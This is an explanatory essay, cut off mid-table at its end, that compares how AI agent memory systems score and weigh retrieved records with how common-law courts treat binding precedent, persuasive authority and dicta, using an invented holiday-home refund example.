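# How AI agents should weigh retrieved records: lessons from binding precedent, persuasive authority and dicta

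## Agent memory and court precedent: the background

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task. On each pass it can read only its context, the text the software gives it, which has a limited length. It has no access to what happened last month unless a person or program wrote it down and adds it to the context. Agent memory is the software that keeps these records (rules, past decisions, reports, summaries) and selects a few of them for the context when a new task arrives.

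After selecting a record, an agent must still decide how much weight to give it. The same store can hold a firm's refund rule, a remark a manager once made and an email from an outsider, and one request may retrieve all three. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, have long had to weigh past statements in a similar way. They distinguish precedent that a later judge must follow from authority that may only persuade, and they call a judge's passing remarks dicta.

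### Write, store, retrieve, act

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes memory with two functions. The first determines the agent's next action from the current input, what the agent reads from memory, and its goals. The second determines the new state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action and any feedback that followed. Because the agent's actions affect what it later reads from memory, one bad record can affect many later steps.

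AWS's *How it works*, the documentation for a memory service sold by Amazon's cloud business, gives the full default prompts for writing records. The service saves each message as an event with a time and the sender's identity. A background process then uses a model to extract lasting facts from the user's messages. Under another prompt, the model compares each new fact with the existing records and adds a record, merges the fact into an old one, or skips it. The default format for factual records has one required field, "fact", which holds a sentence of text. The service keeps the sender's identifier in the record's storage path, but the format has no field for whether the sender had the authority to settle the matter.

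Other products store whole files. Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool* describes how its Claude models create, edit and delete text files in a directory. The models are automatically instructed to check this directory before doing anything else. In the page's customer-service example, the model lists the directory, finds one file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, opens the guidelines and offers help based on them. The model receives the files as numbered lines of text, regardless of who wrote them.

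The software usually retrieves records from a large store by comparing meanings. It turns each record, and the new request, into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It scores each record by how closely its list matches the request's, often adjusts the score for other factors, and copies the top few records into the context. This step, *retrieval*, is the best-developed part of the cycle, although *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes its own memory system, observes that the retrieval layer is often a fixed scoring function.

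After the agent acts, the result may also go into the store. Du gives the example of a customer-service agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into one rule: customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. Although nobody in management issued that rule, it would look just like a management rule in the store.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller record with eight fields, including the content, the authority that lets it influence an action, the scope within which the agent may use it, and its provenance, meaning the sources and changes that produced it. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Of the 435 works on persistent agents they coded, 269 dealt with retrieval, 87 with any kind of validation between writing a record and relying on it, and 72 with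 authority. Some commercial products do better on provenance than the research literature suggests. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from, as well as shared stores that an agent may read but not change. Giving developers a log is different, though, from giving the model a label to read next to the record.

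### A refund request and five records

The following example is invented, and kept small on purpose. An agent decides refund requests for a firm that rents out holiday homes. The firm is the agent's operator, the organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions. The agent's store holds five records that bear on refunds:

- (A) The operator's rule: guests must report faults within 72 hours, and refunds above 300 euros need a manager.
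- (B) A manager's decision, with reasons, to refund a guest who had no heating for two of five nights. That guest had reported the fault on day one and stayed on. The manager remarked that a closed pool would get the same treatment.
- (C) The agent's own earlier denial of a similar request, with no reasons.
- (D) An email from a host, the owner of one of the homes, saying that refunds have a cap of 10%.
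- (E) An automatic summary that reads "Policy: refunds capped at 10%".

In a new request, a guest wants 250 euros back because the pool was closed for two of five nights. The guest reported the closure on day one and stayed.

All five records are about refunds, so a search by meaning could easily return them all, but they conflict. The request passes both tests in record A, since the guest reported the fault in time and 250 euros is below the limit, but A does not cover whether a closed pool qualifies for a refund at all. Record B mentions pools, though the manager was deciding about heating. Record C points towards refusal, and D and E would cap the amount.

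### What a memory score measures

Most scoring formulas derive from Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small town and remembered what they had seen. It scored each record by adding its recency, its importance (rated from 1 to 10 by a model) and its relevance to the current situation. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) reports that the released code gives all three the same weight and that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

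A current relative comes from Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, who built a memory that forgets on purpose. Each record gets an importance score:

importance = α × relevance + β × f / (1 + f) + γ × e^(−δ × age)

Relevance is how closely the record's content matches the recent context, and f is how often the agent has accessed the record. Each access raises the fraction f / (1 + f) by less than the one before, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.01. In practice, Wei and colleagues also gradually discount old accesses when counting f. The last term, recency, starts at 1 for a new record and shrinks as its age in days grows, at a rate that δ sets. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part contributes.

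FadeMem uses this number to decide how long a record lasts, not to rank records for a query. A score of 0.7 or more puts the record in a long-term layer, a score below 0.3 puts it in a short-term layer, and a score in between leaves it where it was. Records fade more slowly in the long-term layer. At the published base rate, a record of zero importance loses half its strength in about 11 days there, compared with 5 days in the short-term layer. A higher score slows the fading further. The system deletes records that become too weak.

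Wei and colleagues do not publish values for the three weights or for δ, so the worked example below assumes that each weight is one third and δ is 0.01 per day. Its relevance figures, access counts and ages are also made up.

| | Record A (operator's rule) | Record E (automatic summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Accesses, f | 4 | 9 |
| f / (1 + f) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Age | 200 days | 10 days |
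| Recency | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Importance | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Record E clears the threshold and moves into long-term memory. Record A does not, and if it began in the short-term layer, it stays there and fades sooner. Swapping only their ages raises A to 0.77 and lowers E to 0.58. This reverses their order even though the firm's chain of command hasn't changed, and one record is still the firm's own rule while the other is still a program-generated summary.

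The second result is no more informative than the first, even though it happens to favour the operator. A score of 0.77 does not mean the agent must obey the record, because a popular note on how to greet guests could get the same score.

An explicit rating of importance does not necessarily fix this. *AURA* (2026), a system of simulated agents, includes such a rating in the score it uses to rank records at retrieval. The default weights are 0.3 for recency, 0.4 for importance and 0.3 for relevance, with the same decay of 0.01. Suppose time runs in days, relevance is as in the table, and the model rates the operator's rule at the full 10 and the summary at only 5. The summary (record E) still ranks higher, with a score of 0.68 against 0.63 for the rule (record A). A designer could raise the weight on importance until the rule ranked first, but the rating does not measure a record's authority.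 AURA prompts a model to rate how important an *event* is, and where no model is available, a keyword rule scores the event's emotional salience. A record of a burst pipe could therefore rate highly even though it has no bearing on who may approve a refund.

Scores that reward use also tend to lower the rank of rules for rare situations. *CAMeR* (2026) multiplies a record's similarity to the query by a weight that grows with use and decays without it, so a perfect match that the agent has never used can rank below a moderate match that it uses all the time. A limit on large refunds, for example, may rank low after going unread for months, even when a request makes it very important.

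The formulas are reasonable, since only so much fits in a context and relevance and recency are sensible guides to what will be useful. After a simulated 30 days of use, FadeMem had kept 82.1% of what Wei and colleagues class as critical facts, which include users' preferences and constraints, while using 55% of the storage. Mem0, a popular memory product, kept 78.4% and did not reduce storage. FadeMem did better, but it still lost nearly a fifth of the critical facts within the simulated month. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that deletion by importance loses constraints before other kinds of memory. Old rules are at further risk in FadeMem because, when a model judges two records contradictory, the newer one weakens the older. If the model judged A and E contradictory, the summary would weaken the operator's rule because the summary is newer.

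Developers could in principle close the gap through testing, by checking whether a retrieved record was authorised to influence the action. But Ding and colleagues find that retrieval benchmarks usually score only the content, so a system passes if it retrieves the right text, even if nobody still authorises its use.

### What a judgment contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a common-law court's typical written judgment into five parts: the facts, the legal issue in dispute, the reasoning about that issue, the ruling that resolves it, and the result (which side won).

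Its example is a dispute over a trust, an arrangement in which one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another. The facts are that a trustee wrongfully gives the property to someone who pays nothing for it. The beneficiary sues to get it back. The recipient replies that the trustee had legal title and the power to transfer it, and that she knew nothing of any wrongdoing. The issue is whether such a recipient must give the property up. In its reasoning, the court explains why it matters that the property was a gift, even though the trustee had the power to transfer it. The ruling is that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust without paying for it must return it, and the result is that this beneficiary wins.

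A court's ruling is easy to confuse with the result of the case. The result concerns two parties and a piece of property. The ruling is useful to a later court because it applies to everyone in the same position.

Record B has roughly this shape. Its facts are two cold nights out of five, a report on day one and a guest who stayed. The issue was whether to refund such a guest, and the manager decided, with reasons, that the firm should. The result was a payment to one person. The remark about pools was not needed to decide the case, since nobody had complained about a pool. Lawyers call such remarks dicta. Record C has a result but no reasoning. Record A is a rule rather than a judgment. It resembles a statute, which a legislature lays down in advance and in fixed words. Record E is also worded like a rule, but it contains nothing beyond that wording.

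A precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law that later courts treat as having special legal significance. Most cases never produce one, because both sides usually accept the same law and disagree about what happened, so the court only has to decide the facts. If the host in the refund example insisted that the pool had been open all week, a finding that it was shut would settle that guest's claim but give the agent no guidance on how much to refund for a closed pool.

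Precedent also differs from how people treat their own past choices. Someone who decided a question last year is normally free to reconsider it, and will use the old decision, if at all, as a shortcut to the right answer. Institutions often treat an earlier decision as a constraint even if they now think it was wrong. In the common law, the strength of that constraint depends heavily on which court made the decision.

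### How courts are ranked

Courts are ranked, and cases move to higher courts by appeal. In England and Wales, most civil cases start in the County Court and can go up to the High Court and then the Court of Appeal. Criminal cases start in the Magistrates' Court. The serious ones move to the Crown Court for trial by jury, and appeals from there also go to the Court of Appeal. The highest court is the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom, which replaced a committee of the House of Lords in 2009. Older accounts of precedent therefore name the House of Lords as the highest court. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Parliament and the UK justice system*, a guide to the courts, states that the Supreme Court's decisions are binding on all the courts below. There is no automatic right to be heard there. A case must usually raise an arguable point of law of general public importance, so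 the court mainly hears the kind of dispute that sets precedents.

The federal courts of the United States have three levels. The Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary* lists 94 district courts, where cases begin, 13 courts of appeals above them, and one Supreme Court at the top. OpenStax's *The Federal Court System* gives the general rule that the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. Among the courts of appeals, a district court must follow the one for its own circuit, and most circuits cover a region of the country.

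According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a court must follow an earlier decision depends on which court made it. A lower court must follow a higher court's decisions and cannot overrule them. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, though they can overrule them in limited circumstances. A higher court is generally free to disagree with a lower one.

A judge can tell a ruling's rank before reading its reasoning, because the judgment names the court that gave it. Age and popularity do not change that rank, so a decades-old Supreme Court ruling that is hardly ever cited still outranks last week's district court decision. FadeMem's formula would favour the district court's decision because it is newer, and probably also because it is used more. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent to the court's name would be a note of who produced each record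 and what that person may decide, which Record E currently lacks.

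## Binding and persuasive authority

A court's name can determine how much its ruling counts because authority, as lawyers and philosophers use the word, depends on a statement's source, not its content. People treat a statement as authoritative when they see the fact that a certain person or body made it as a reason to follow it. The legal philosopher Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, calls this a *content-independent* reason and contrasts it with a *substantive* reason, which works only for someone who believes it. For example, he eats spinach because it is good for him, and he would not have that reason if he thought it wasn't. A parent who has run out of arguments about homework and shouts "Because I said so!" is giving a content-independent reason, since the child is supposed to do the homework whether or not the arguments were any good.

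In 1916 Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer who had no contract with it. Cardozo thought this was the best rule. A judge in a lower New York court must apply it even if she thinks it's a bad one, simply because Cardozo's court decided the point. Schauer (1992) writes in *The Questions of Authority* that, in law, a foolish statement from the Supreme Court outweighs a sensible one from a friend of his.

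People use books in both ways. Schauer learned from a book on bridge not to lead away from a king, and can now explain why without mentioning the book. He also knows how to hold a golf club, but the only reason he can give is that every golf book he has read recommends that grip. If someone proved all instruction books worthless, he would still have a reason for his bridge play but none for his grip.

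Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, thinks Schauer exaggerates how rarely that court follows precedent, but accepts his account of what following one means. On this account, a judge who follows a precedent treats the earlier decision itself as a reason, rather than only as a source of arguments that would be as good if no court had relied on them. Precedent and policy often favour the same result, and in those cases nobody can tell from the result which of them moved the judge. The same difficulty arises with an agent. A firm that wants to know whether its agent obeys a refund rule or merely agrees with it has to look at requests the agent would have decided differently without the rule.

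### Being right and settling the matter

A source can matter because it is likely to be right, or because it has the job of deciding. Philosophers call these *theoretical* and *practical* authority. (*Two Logics of Authority* draws a similar line between "epistemic" and "decisionist" authority.)

Experts have theoretical authority. *Reasoning with Persuasive Precedent* (Reyes Barros, 2016) explains that an expert's assertion gives listeners a reason to believe there are good reasons for it, even if they don't know what those reasons are. A person in charge who orders "Be quiet!" has practical authority. The order shows people what that person would prefer, but it also gives them a new reason to be quiet.

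A court's decision can have binding or persuasive authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made (who decided it, who argued it, and what evidence and how much time they had) give good grounds for thinking it correct. In some legal systems, earlier decisions officially have only theoretical authority. Lawyers may cite them, but the court must justify its ruling from other materials, such as legislation. Common-law precedents also have practical authority, because they partly determine what the law is.

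The difference between binding and persuasive authority becomes clear when the source is wrong. An expert's opinion loses its force once the listener learns that the expert misread the data. But the common law requires a lower court to follow a higher court's decision even when it finds the reasoning bad. In 1997 Judge Garza, of a federal court of appeals, wrote that he was for the second time "forced to follow" a Supreme Court opinion he believed contrary to the Constitution.

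Record A, the holiday-home firm's own rule, has practical authority of this sort. It requires a manager's approval for refunds above 300 euros. Nobody has to believe that 300 is a better limit than 280 or 350, because somebody had to choose a limit and the firm did. An agent with excellent evidence that 350 would work better must still get a manager's approval for a refund of 320.

### When a precedent binds

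A past decision binds a later court if it meets four conditions:

- **Rank and jurisdiction.** The court that decided it stands above the later court in the same system, or is the same court in a system where courts must follow themselves.
- **A holding.** The statement is the court's ruling on a disputed point of law, and not a dictum.
- **Relevantly the same facts.** No two cases are identical, so the question is whether they match in the respects that matter legally.
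- **Continued force.** No court with the power to overrule the decision has done so, and no later statute has displaced it.

A higher-ranking court's decisions bind a judge only if that court has jurisdiction over hers. In Schauer's example, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the court of appeals for her region. She may ignore the Third Circuit, which is also a court of appeals, as well as the High Court of Australia and the *Harvard Law Review*.

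A precedent can still bind lower courts after the court that set it has stopped relying on it. *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, required federal courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency on that basis since 2016. Lower courts nevertheless kept relying on *Chevron* until the justices overruled it in June 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) recounts.

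When all four conditions hold, the later court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that matters. Reyes Barros quotes the legal scholar Sir Carleton Allen, who observed that a judge "places the fetters on his own hands", because the judge decides whether the earlier case fits.

A binding source doesn't always prevail. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from a man he had murdered, although the words of the statute on wills allowed it. On Schauer's reading, the statute kept its authority but a stronger reason outweighed it. His view, which Edmundson quotes and endorses, is that a duty can give way and still be a duty if the reason for overriding it must meet a threshold. A court that may drop any precedent it believes wrong has no doctrine of precedent, because it would need the same reason to decide differently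 if the precedent didn't exist. The precedent has some force if the court needs a better reason than its own disagreement to depart from it. By the same test, a rule that an agent follows only when it agrees does not bind that agent.

### Schauer's argument against "persuasive authority"

Law students learn to contrast binding authority with persuasive authority. Decisions from other jurisdictions, legal textbooks and journal articles belong to the persuasive kind, and a judge supposedly follows them only when their reasoning convinces her. Schauer argues that the phrase confuses being persuaded by reasons with deferring to a source one was free to ignore. His argument runs as follows:

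1. A statement has authority for someone only if its source, whatever its content, gives that person a reason to follow it.
2. To be persuaded of a conclusion is to accept the substantive reasons for it.
3. A judge who accepts those reasons no longer needs the source. She has learned something from a foreign court, just as she might have learned it from her brother-in-law.
4. A judge who follows the foreign court because of what court it is need not accept its reasons.
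5. So a given use of a source can be persuasive or authoritative, but not both at once, and "persuasive authority" contradicts itself.

Schauer also observes that American judges who cite other jurisdictions often refer to the "weight of judicial opinion" or to what "most courts have held". These judges are counting conclusions. A persuaded judge would be expected to explain the other court's reasoning and why it convinced her, but Schauer thinks this is much less common. He offers no count and admits that working out the exact proportions would be too daunting.

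He concludes that the real difference between these sources and binding ones is that a judge may leave these out. He therefore calls them *optional* and sorts sources by what a judge may do with them. She must use *mandatory* sources, may use or ignore optional ones (also called permissive), and may not use *prohibited* ones, such as astrology, the *National Enquirer* or a private chat with her brother. Citing a prohibited source would embarrass her professionally.

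Optional sources can still have authority in the full, content-independent sense. A Tenth Circuit judge with a securities case who doubts her grasp of the field may defer to the Second Circuit, which has a reputation for expertise there, even if she can't assess its reasoning and half suspects it is mistaken. She defers because she thinks the Second Circuit is more likely to be right than she is.

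Schauer suggests that the line between permitted and prohibited sources may matter more than the line between mandatory and optional ones, because it determines which sources anyone can use in an argument. This is why some appeal courts deny precedential effect to opinions they wrote quickly for the parties alone. They don't want later judges to give those opinions any weight, even as non-binding reasons.

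It is hard to stop people from using a source once they can see it. In *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court tried to stop its ruling from serving as a precedent. Over the next eight years the Court never cited the case, but state and lower federal courts cited it 221 times. Schauer suspects that a rule stripping decisions of precedential effect may be ineffective if lawyers can still cite them. A developer who labels a record "not authoritative" but still puts it in the model's context has reason to suspect that the label may not stop the model from relying on it.

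Sources can also move from one class to another through use. English courts once refused to hear citations of living authors, but that practice faded after the House of Lords cited one in 1945. Massachusetts appeal courts have cited a single handbook on evidence more than a thousand times, and a lawyer would now be foolish to argue a point of evidence there without addressing it. In law, this happens because many judges chose to rely on the source when each could have declined. When software retrieves Record E nine times, the record's usage score rises even though nobody has accepted it as a rule.

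### The reply from Reyes Barros

Reyes Barros argues that persuasion and authority are compatible. A student hears the right answer, with the right reasons, from a classmate but still wants to know what the teacher thinks. When the teacher agrees, the student accepts the reasons more readily, so the teacher's authority has helped to persuade. Some beliefs rest entirely on authority. Most people, for example, believe that Napoleon existed only because reliable sources say so.

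A reviewer objected that this misses Schauer's point, which was only that nobody can treat something as a practical authority and as a substantive reason at the same time. Reyes Barros answers that Schauer's own definition covers reasons to believe as well as reasons to act. If authority can help ground a belief, the general claim fails.

He also objects to the word "optional" because judges give some non-binding sources more weight than others. They usually prefer a domestic court to a foreign one of equal standing, for example. This makes sense if sources can be more or less persuasive, but it sounds odd to call them more or less optional. He concedes that this alone is not enough to reject the term. He also takes a puzzle from the philosopher Grant Lamond: if a judge is free to ignore a source and thinks it wrong, why would she ever defer to it? He quotes Richard Bronaugh, who points out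 that a judge may openly regret following a binding precedent, but nobody follows a merely persuasive one and regrets the result.

Reyes Barros concludes that persuasive sources are theoretical authorities that give practical reasons. A view is more likely to be sound if a respected court has taken it, and a reason to believe that something ought to be done is already a reason to do it. He thinks such sources are most useful to a judge who doubts a binding precedent and is looking for grounds to distinguish it.

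The two accounts are closer than they look. The Tenth Circuit judge in the securities case is relying on theoretical authority in Reyes Barros's sense. The case also answers Lamond's puzzle, because a novice who suspects an expert is wrong can still sensibly trust the expert's judgment over her own suspicion. Much of the remaining disagreement is over definitions. Miotto Lopes (2025), in *Arguing From Authority*, argues that hardly anyone can model arguments from authority without taking a side on what authority is.

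Each side makes a point that agents need. Reyes Barros explains why non-binding records deserve different weights, and Schauer is right to distinguish using a record's reasons from trusting its source. The two uses require different checks. Before adopting the reasoning in Record B, the manager's decision on the broken heating, an agent has to ask whether it fits a closed pool. If the agent instead trusts Record B because a manager wrote it, it has to confirm that a manager did.

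### The Skidmore factors

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) contains a well-known statement of what gives a non-binding source its weight. Seven employees of a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, sued for overtime pay for the three and a half to four nights a week they had agreed to spend in or near the company's fire hall. On those nights they could sleep, play pool or listen to the radio as long as they answered alarms, which were rare.

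Congress had left it to the courts to decide what counted as working time. It had also created an Administrator to enforce the law, and he had published a bulletin about employees on call. In this case he thought that all the men's time on call should count as work except the time they spent sleeping and eating. No statute specified how much the courts should defer to him.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Administrator's views did not bind judges as a higher court's ruling might. He had not heard two opposing sides, but he had formed his views as part of his official duty, with more specialised experience and wider investigations than a judge was likely to have. Their weight in a given case would depend on the evident thoroughness of his consideration, the validity of his reasoning, its consistency with earlier and later pronouncements, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade,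 if lacking power to control". The justices did not simply adopt his answer but sent the case back, because the trial court had wrongly assumed that waiting could not be work.

The list mixes reasons based on content with reasons based on the source, which Schauer wants to separate. A reader checks the validity of reasoning by looking at the content. Thoroughness, consistency and experience are signs that the source is reliable, and a judge can use them even where she can't follow the technical argument. The court gave another reason for giving weight to the Administrator's views, which has little to do with whether he was right. He would enforce the law according to his own policies, so employers would face two standards if courts applied a different one. The court said the two should differ only for very good reasons.

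*Chevron* later gave many agency interpretations much more force, until the U.S. Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The six-justice majority held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means. An agency's view may inform that judgment but can't replace it. *Chevron* had given agencies a limited practical authority, in that an agency's choice settled the matter if it fell within the range of reasonable readings. *Loper Bright* left agencies' readings with only theoretical authority. The Court quoted the *Skidmore* factors with approval and added that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency issued it at about the same time as the statute and has kept to it since.

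An exception applies when Congress gives an agency discretion to decide something. The U.S. Supreme Court then expects judges to respect the agency's choice as long as it stays within the limits of that grant and reflects reasoned decision-making. Without such a grant, an agency's choice doesn't bind judges, however much expertise the agency has.

Courts disagree about how much of the older *Skidmore* test survives. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts were divided a year after *Loper Bright*. According to Mondaq's *Post Loper Bright Courts Differ on How to Handle Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned in one immigration case that it could no longer defer to an agency but could give "due respect" to its interpretation if that was thorough and well reasoned. Other courts have questioned whether *Skidmore* still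 has any role. Jacobi and Mickel (2025) argue in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* that the test is now central.

Government win rates don't settle the disagreement. *Lisandra Ortiz Quoted on Skidmore Deference in Law360*, a note from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports Justice Department data in which the government won about 60% of challenges after the 2024 ruling, much as it had before. But an agency can win because a judge gave weight to its view or because she read the statute the same way on her own, and a win rate doesn't show how often each happens.

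### Foreign and lower courts

A higher court sometimes cites sources that cannot bind it. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles. Justice Kennedy noted in his opinion that the result agreed with the "overwhelming weight of international opinion". An earlier juvenile death penalty case, *Thompson v. Oklahoma*, also mentioned the views of professional organisations and of countries that share an Anglo-American heritage.

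Schauer points out that neither opinion describes how the foreign courts and nations reasoned. Their agreement is supposed to add weight by itself, although he doesn't claim that it decided the cases. Lower courts can acquire the same sort of weight. His examples of judges who have looked to the Second Circuit on securities law include Justice Blackmun, dissenting in a 1975 Supreme Court case, and the Third Circuit, which in 1977 credited the Second Circuit with "especial expertise".

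Expertise and wide agreement are different grounds for trust. Agreement among many courts counts for a lot if they considered the question separately, and for much less if most of them copied the first. Schauer suspects that Justice Scalia, a leading opponent of citing foreign law, regarded international opinion as a product of groupthink. Whether or not that was fair, it is the right kind of objection to relying on the number of courts that agree.

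### What a record may do for an agent

An agent can sort records into the same three classes. A record *settles* a question if it comes from someone entitled to decide that question, covers the case and is still in force. A record *counts as evidence* if it makes some answer more or less likely to be right. A record is *barred* if the agent may not use it for the question at all.

A record's class depends on the question it is used to answer. The host's email (Record D) can be barred as a source of refund terms and still be useful evidence of when the pool closed. A single trust score for the whole email would not reflect this difference.

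An agent that needs permission still has to get it, however strong the evidence that it would be granted. Suppose a guest asks for 400 euros, and the agent retrieves thirty earlier cases in which the manager approved similar sums. The agent may conclude that she is 98% likely to approve this one, but it still has to ask her, because Record A requires a manager's approval. Similarly, under the *Skidmore* factors, a very thorough agency opinion may persuade a court but never binds it.

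Evidence can, however, help show that a binding rule exists. The automatic summary (Record E), which reads "Policy: refunds capped at 10%", cannot create a cap, but it may be a sign that someone with the power to create one did so.

### One source or three

The strength of such a sign is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the record would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a record like E would turn up in 40% of firms that have a 10% cap and in 10% of firms that don't. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Bayes' rule then gives:

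new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the agent starts with even odds, the record raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The agent might find three such records. If three people wrote them independently, so that one person's being mistaken didn't affect the chance that the others were, each record multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two are copies of the third, they would exist whether or not the third was true, so each has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

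| What the agent retrieved | Odds that the cap exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent records | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two records, the second with an even chance of being a copy | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| Three independent records | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one record | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If a record has a 20% chance of being wrong, an agent that mistakes three copies of it for three independent sources will put that chance at about 1.5%.

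Even a partial risk of copying greatly weakens the second record as evidence. The row with an even chance of a copy assumes that the second writer either copies the first record or makes a fresh judgment as reliable as the first writer's. If the cap exists, the second record appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The second record's likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.27, instead of 4.

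The starting odds also matter. If the agent had initially put the chance of a cap at 10%, perhaps because the operator's written rule doesn't mention one, a single record with a ratio of 4 would raise it only to about 31%.

The *Skidmore* factors fit into this calculation. A thorough inquiry is less likely to produce a false report, so it raises the ratio. Consistency raises it only if someone reconsidered the question each time, because an office can be consistent just by copying last year's guidance. Self-interest can bring the ratio down to 1. If a host would send an email about a 10% cap whether or not one existed, the email is no evidence of a cap.

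An agent should exclude some records entirely instead of just giving them a low weight. One person can send it as many emails as they like. If each email made a claim seem even slightly more likely, and the agent failed to notice that they all came from the same person, enough emails would persuade it of anything.

### A provisional classification

The five records in the refund example can now be sorted provisionally.

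| Record | What it can settle | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A, the operator's rule | The 72-hour deadline, and who approves refunds above 300 euros | Little about whether a closed pool qualifies |
| B, the manager's decision | Perhaps later heating cases like that one | How the manager would treat a closed pool |
| C, the agent's earlier denial | Nothing | Very little, since it has no reasons |
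| D, the host's email | Nothing; barred as a source of refund terms | Facts about the home, such as when the pool closed |
| E, the automatic summary | Nothing, unless someone traces it to a person who could set a cap | That a cap may exist |

Record A is the easiest to weigh, assuming the firm hasn't withdrawn it. The weight of Record B depends on whether the firm intends managers' decisions to bind later cases, as common-law precedents do, or treats them as useful examples, as some other legal systems treat their cases. The store doesn't contain that information. If the decisions are only examples, all of B is evidence rather than a binding rule. The remark about pools is a dictum, so it doesn't settle the question in either case.

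Record C does badly on every *Skidmore* factor that an agent could check, because nobody can see how carefully the agent behind it considered the request, what its reasoning was or whether it decided other cases the same way. Record C also may not be independent. If that agent refused the earlier guest because it had read Record E, and a program had produced Record E by summarising the host's email, then the three records against the guest (C, D and E) all rest on the word of one host, who has no authority over the firm's refunds.

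## The part of a record that carries authority: holdings and dicta

A precedent binds later courts only through its holding, but a long opinion also contains background, answers to losing arguments, imagined cases and advice. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, observe that judges sometimes state their holding precisely but more often leave readers to work it out. Judge Henry Friendly, of a federal court of appeals, wrote that a judge "cannot transmute dictum into decision by waving a wand", so a statement introduced with "we hold that" may still be dictum.

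An agent has the same task when it reads Record B, in which the manager gives a reasoned decision about the broken heating and makes a passing remark about pools.

### Four tests on one judgment

Tyler, in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020), uses the example of a statute that bans vehicles from a park. A woman rides her tricycle there and a court convicts her. A higher court throws out the conviction because human-powered objects aren't vehicles. Suppose the higher court's judgment contains four statements, of which the last three are invented to bring out how the tests differ:

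1. Human-powered objects are not vehicles.
2. The park had no sign at its gate, and without a sign nobody can commit the offence.
3. The ban covers the park's paths as well as its lawns. (The rider had argued that it covered only the lawns.)
4. Nobody may bring a grill into the park either.

The oldest test comes from Eugene Wambaugh's *The Study of Cases*, a textbook of the 1890s. The reader states a proposition carefully, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed version. If it could, the proposition is a dictum. A court that thought grills were welcome would still have freed the rider, so the remark about grills is a dictum. If the court had thought human-powered objects were vehicles and had no other ground for freeing her, it would have upheld the conviction, which makes Statement 1 the holding.

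Arthur Goodhart proposed a different test in 1930. In his view, a judge makes law by choosing which facts are material, and the holding is that those facts lead to the court's result. He presumed that facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that other facts are material, unless the judge indicates otherwise. The rider's name and the date of the ride are therefore immaterial, but the human power is material because the court relied on it.

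Goodhart was trying to improve on a cruder approach that treats only the facts and the outcome as binding. Under it, a later court could convict a cyclist by supposing that tricycles are exempt because they are slow, even though the first court never mentioned speed. The U.S. Supreme Court has done something similar. In 1935 it upheld limits on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission because their duties weren't purely executive. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld limits on removing a prosecutor whose duties were purely executive. It still treated the 1935 case as good law, because the new reasoning would not have changed the old outcome.

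Abramowicz and Stearns base their own definition of a holding on the court's reasoning. As Tyler quotes it, a holding consists of the "propositions along the chosen decisional path or paths of reasoning" that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment.

Under the broadest test, which Tyler calls the *adjudicative model*, a holding is any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, whether or not it affected who won. Courts in Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota use it, as does the Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the western states.

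| Statement in the tricycle judgment | Inversion | Material facts | Decisional path | Adjudicative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as the only ground | Holding | Holding | Holding | Holding |
| 1 and 2, as alternative grounds | Both dicta | Both holdings | Both holdings | Both holdings |
| 3, the ban covers the paths | Dictum | Dictum | Dictum | Holding |
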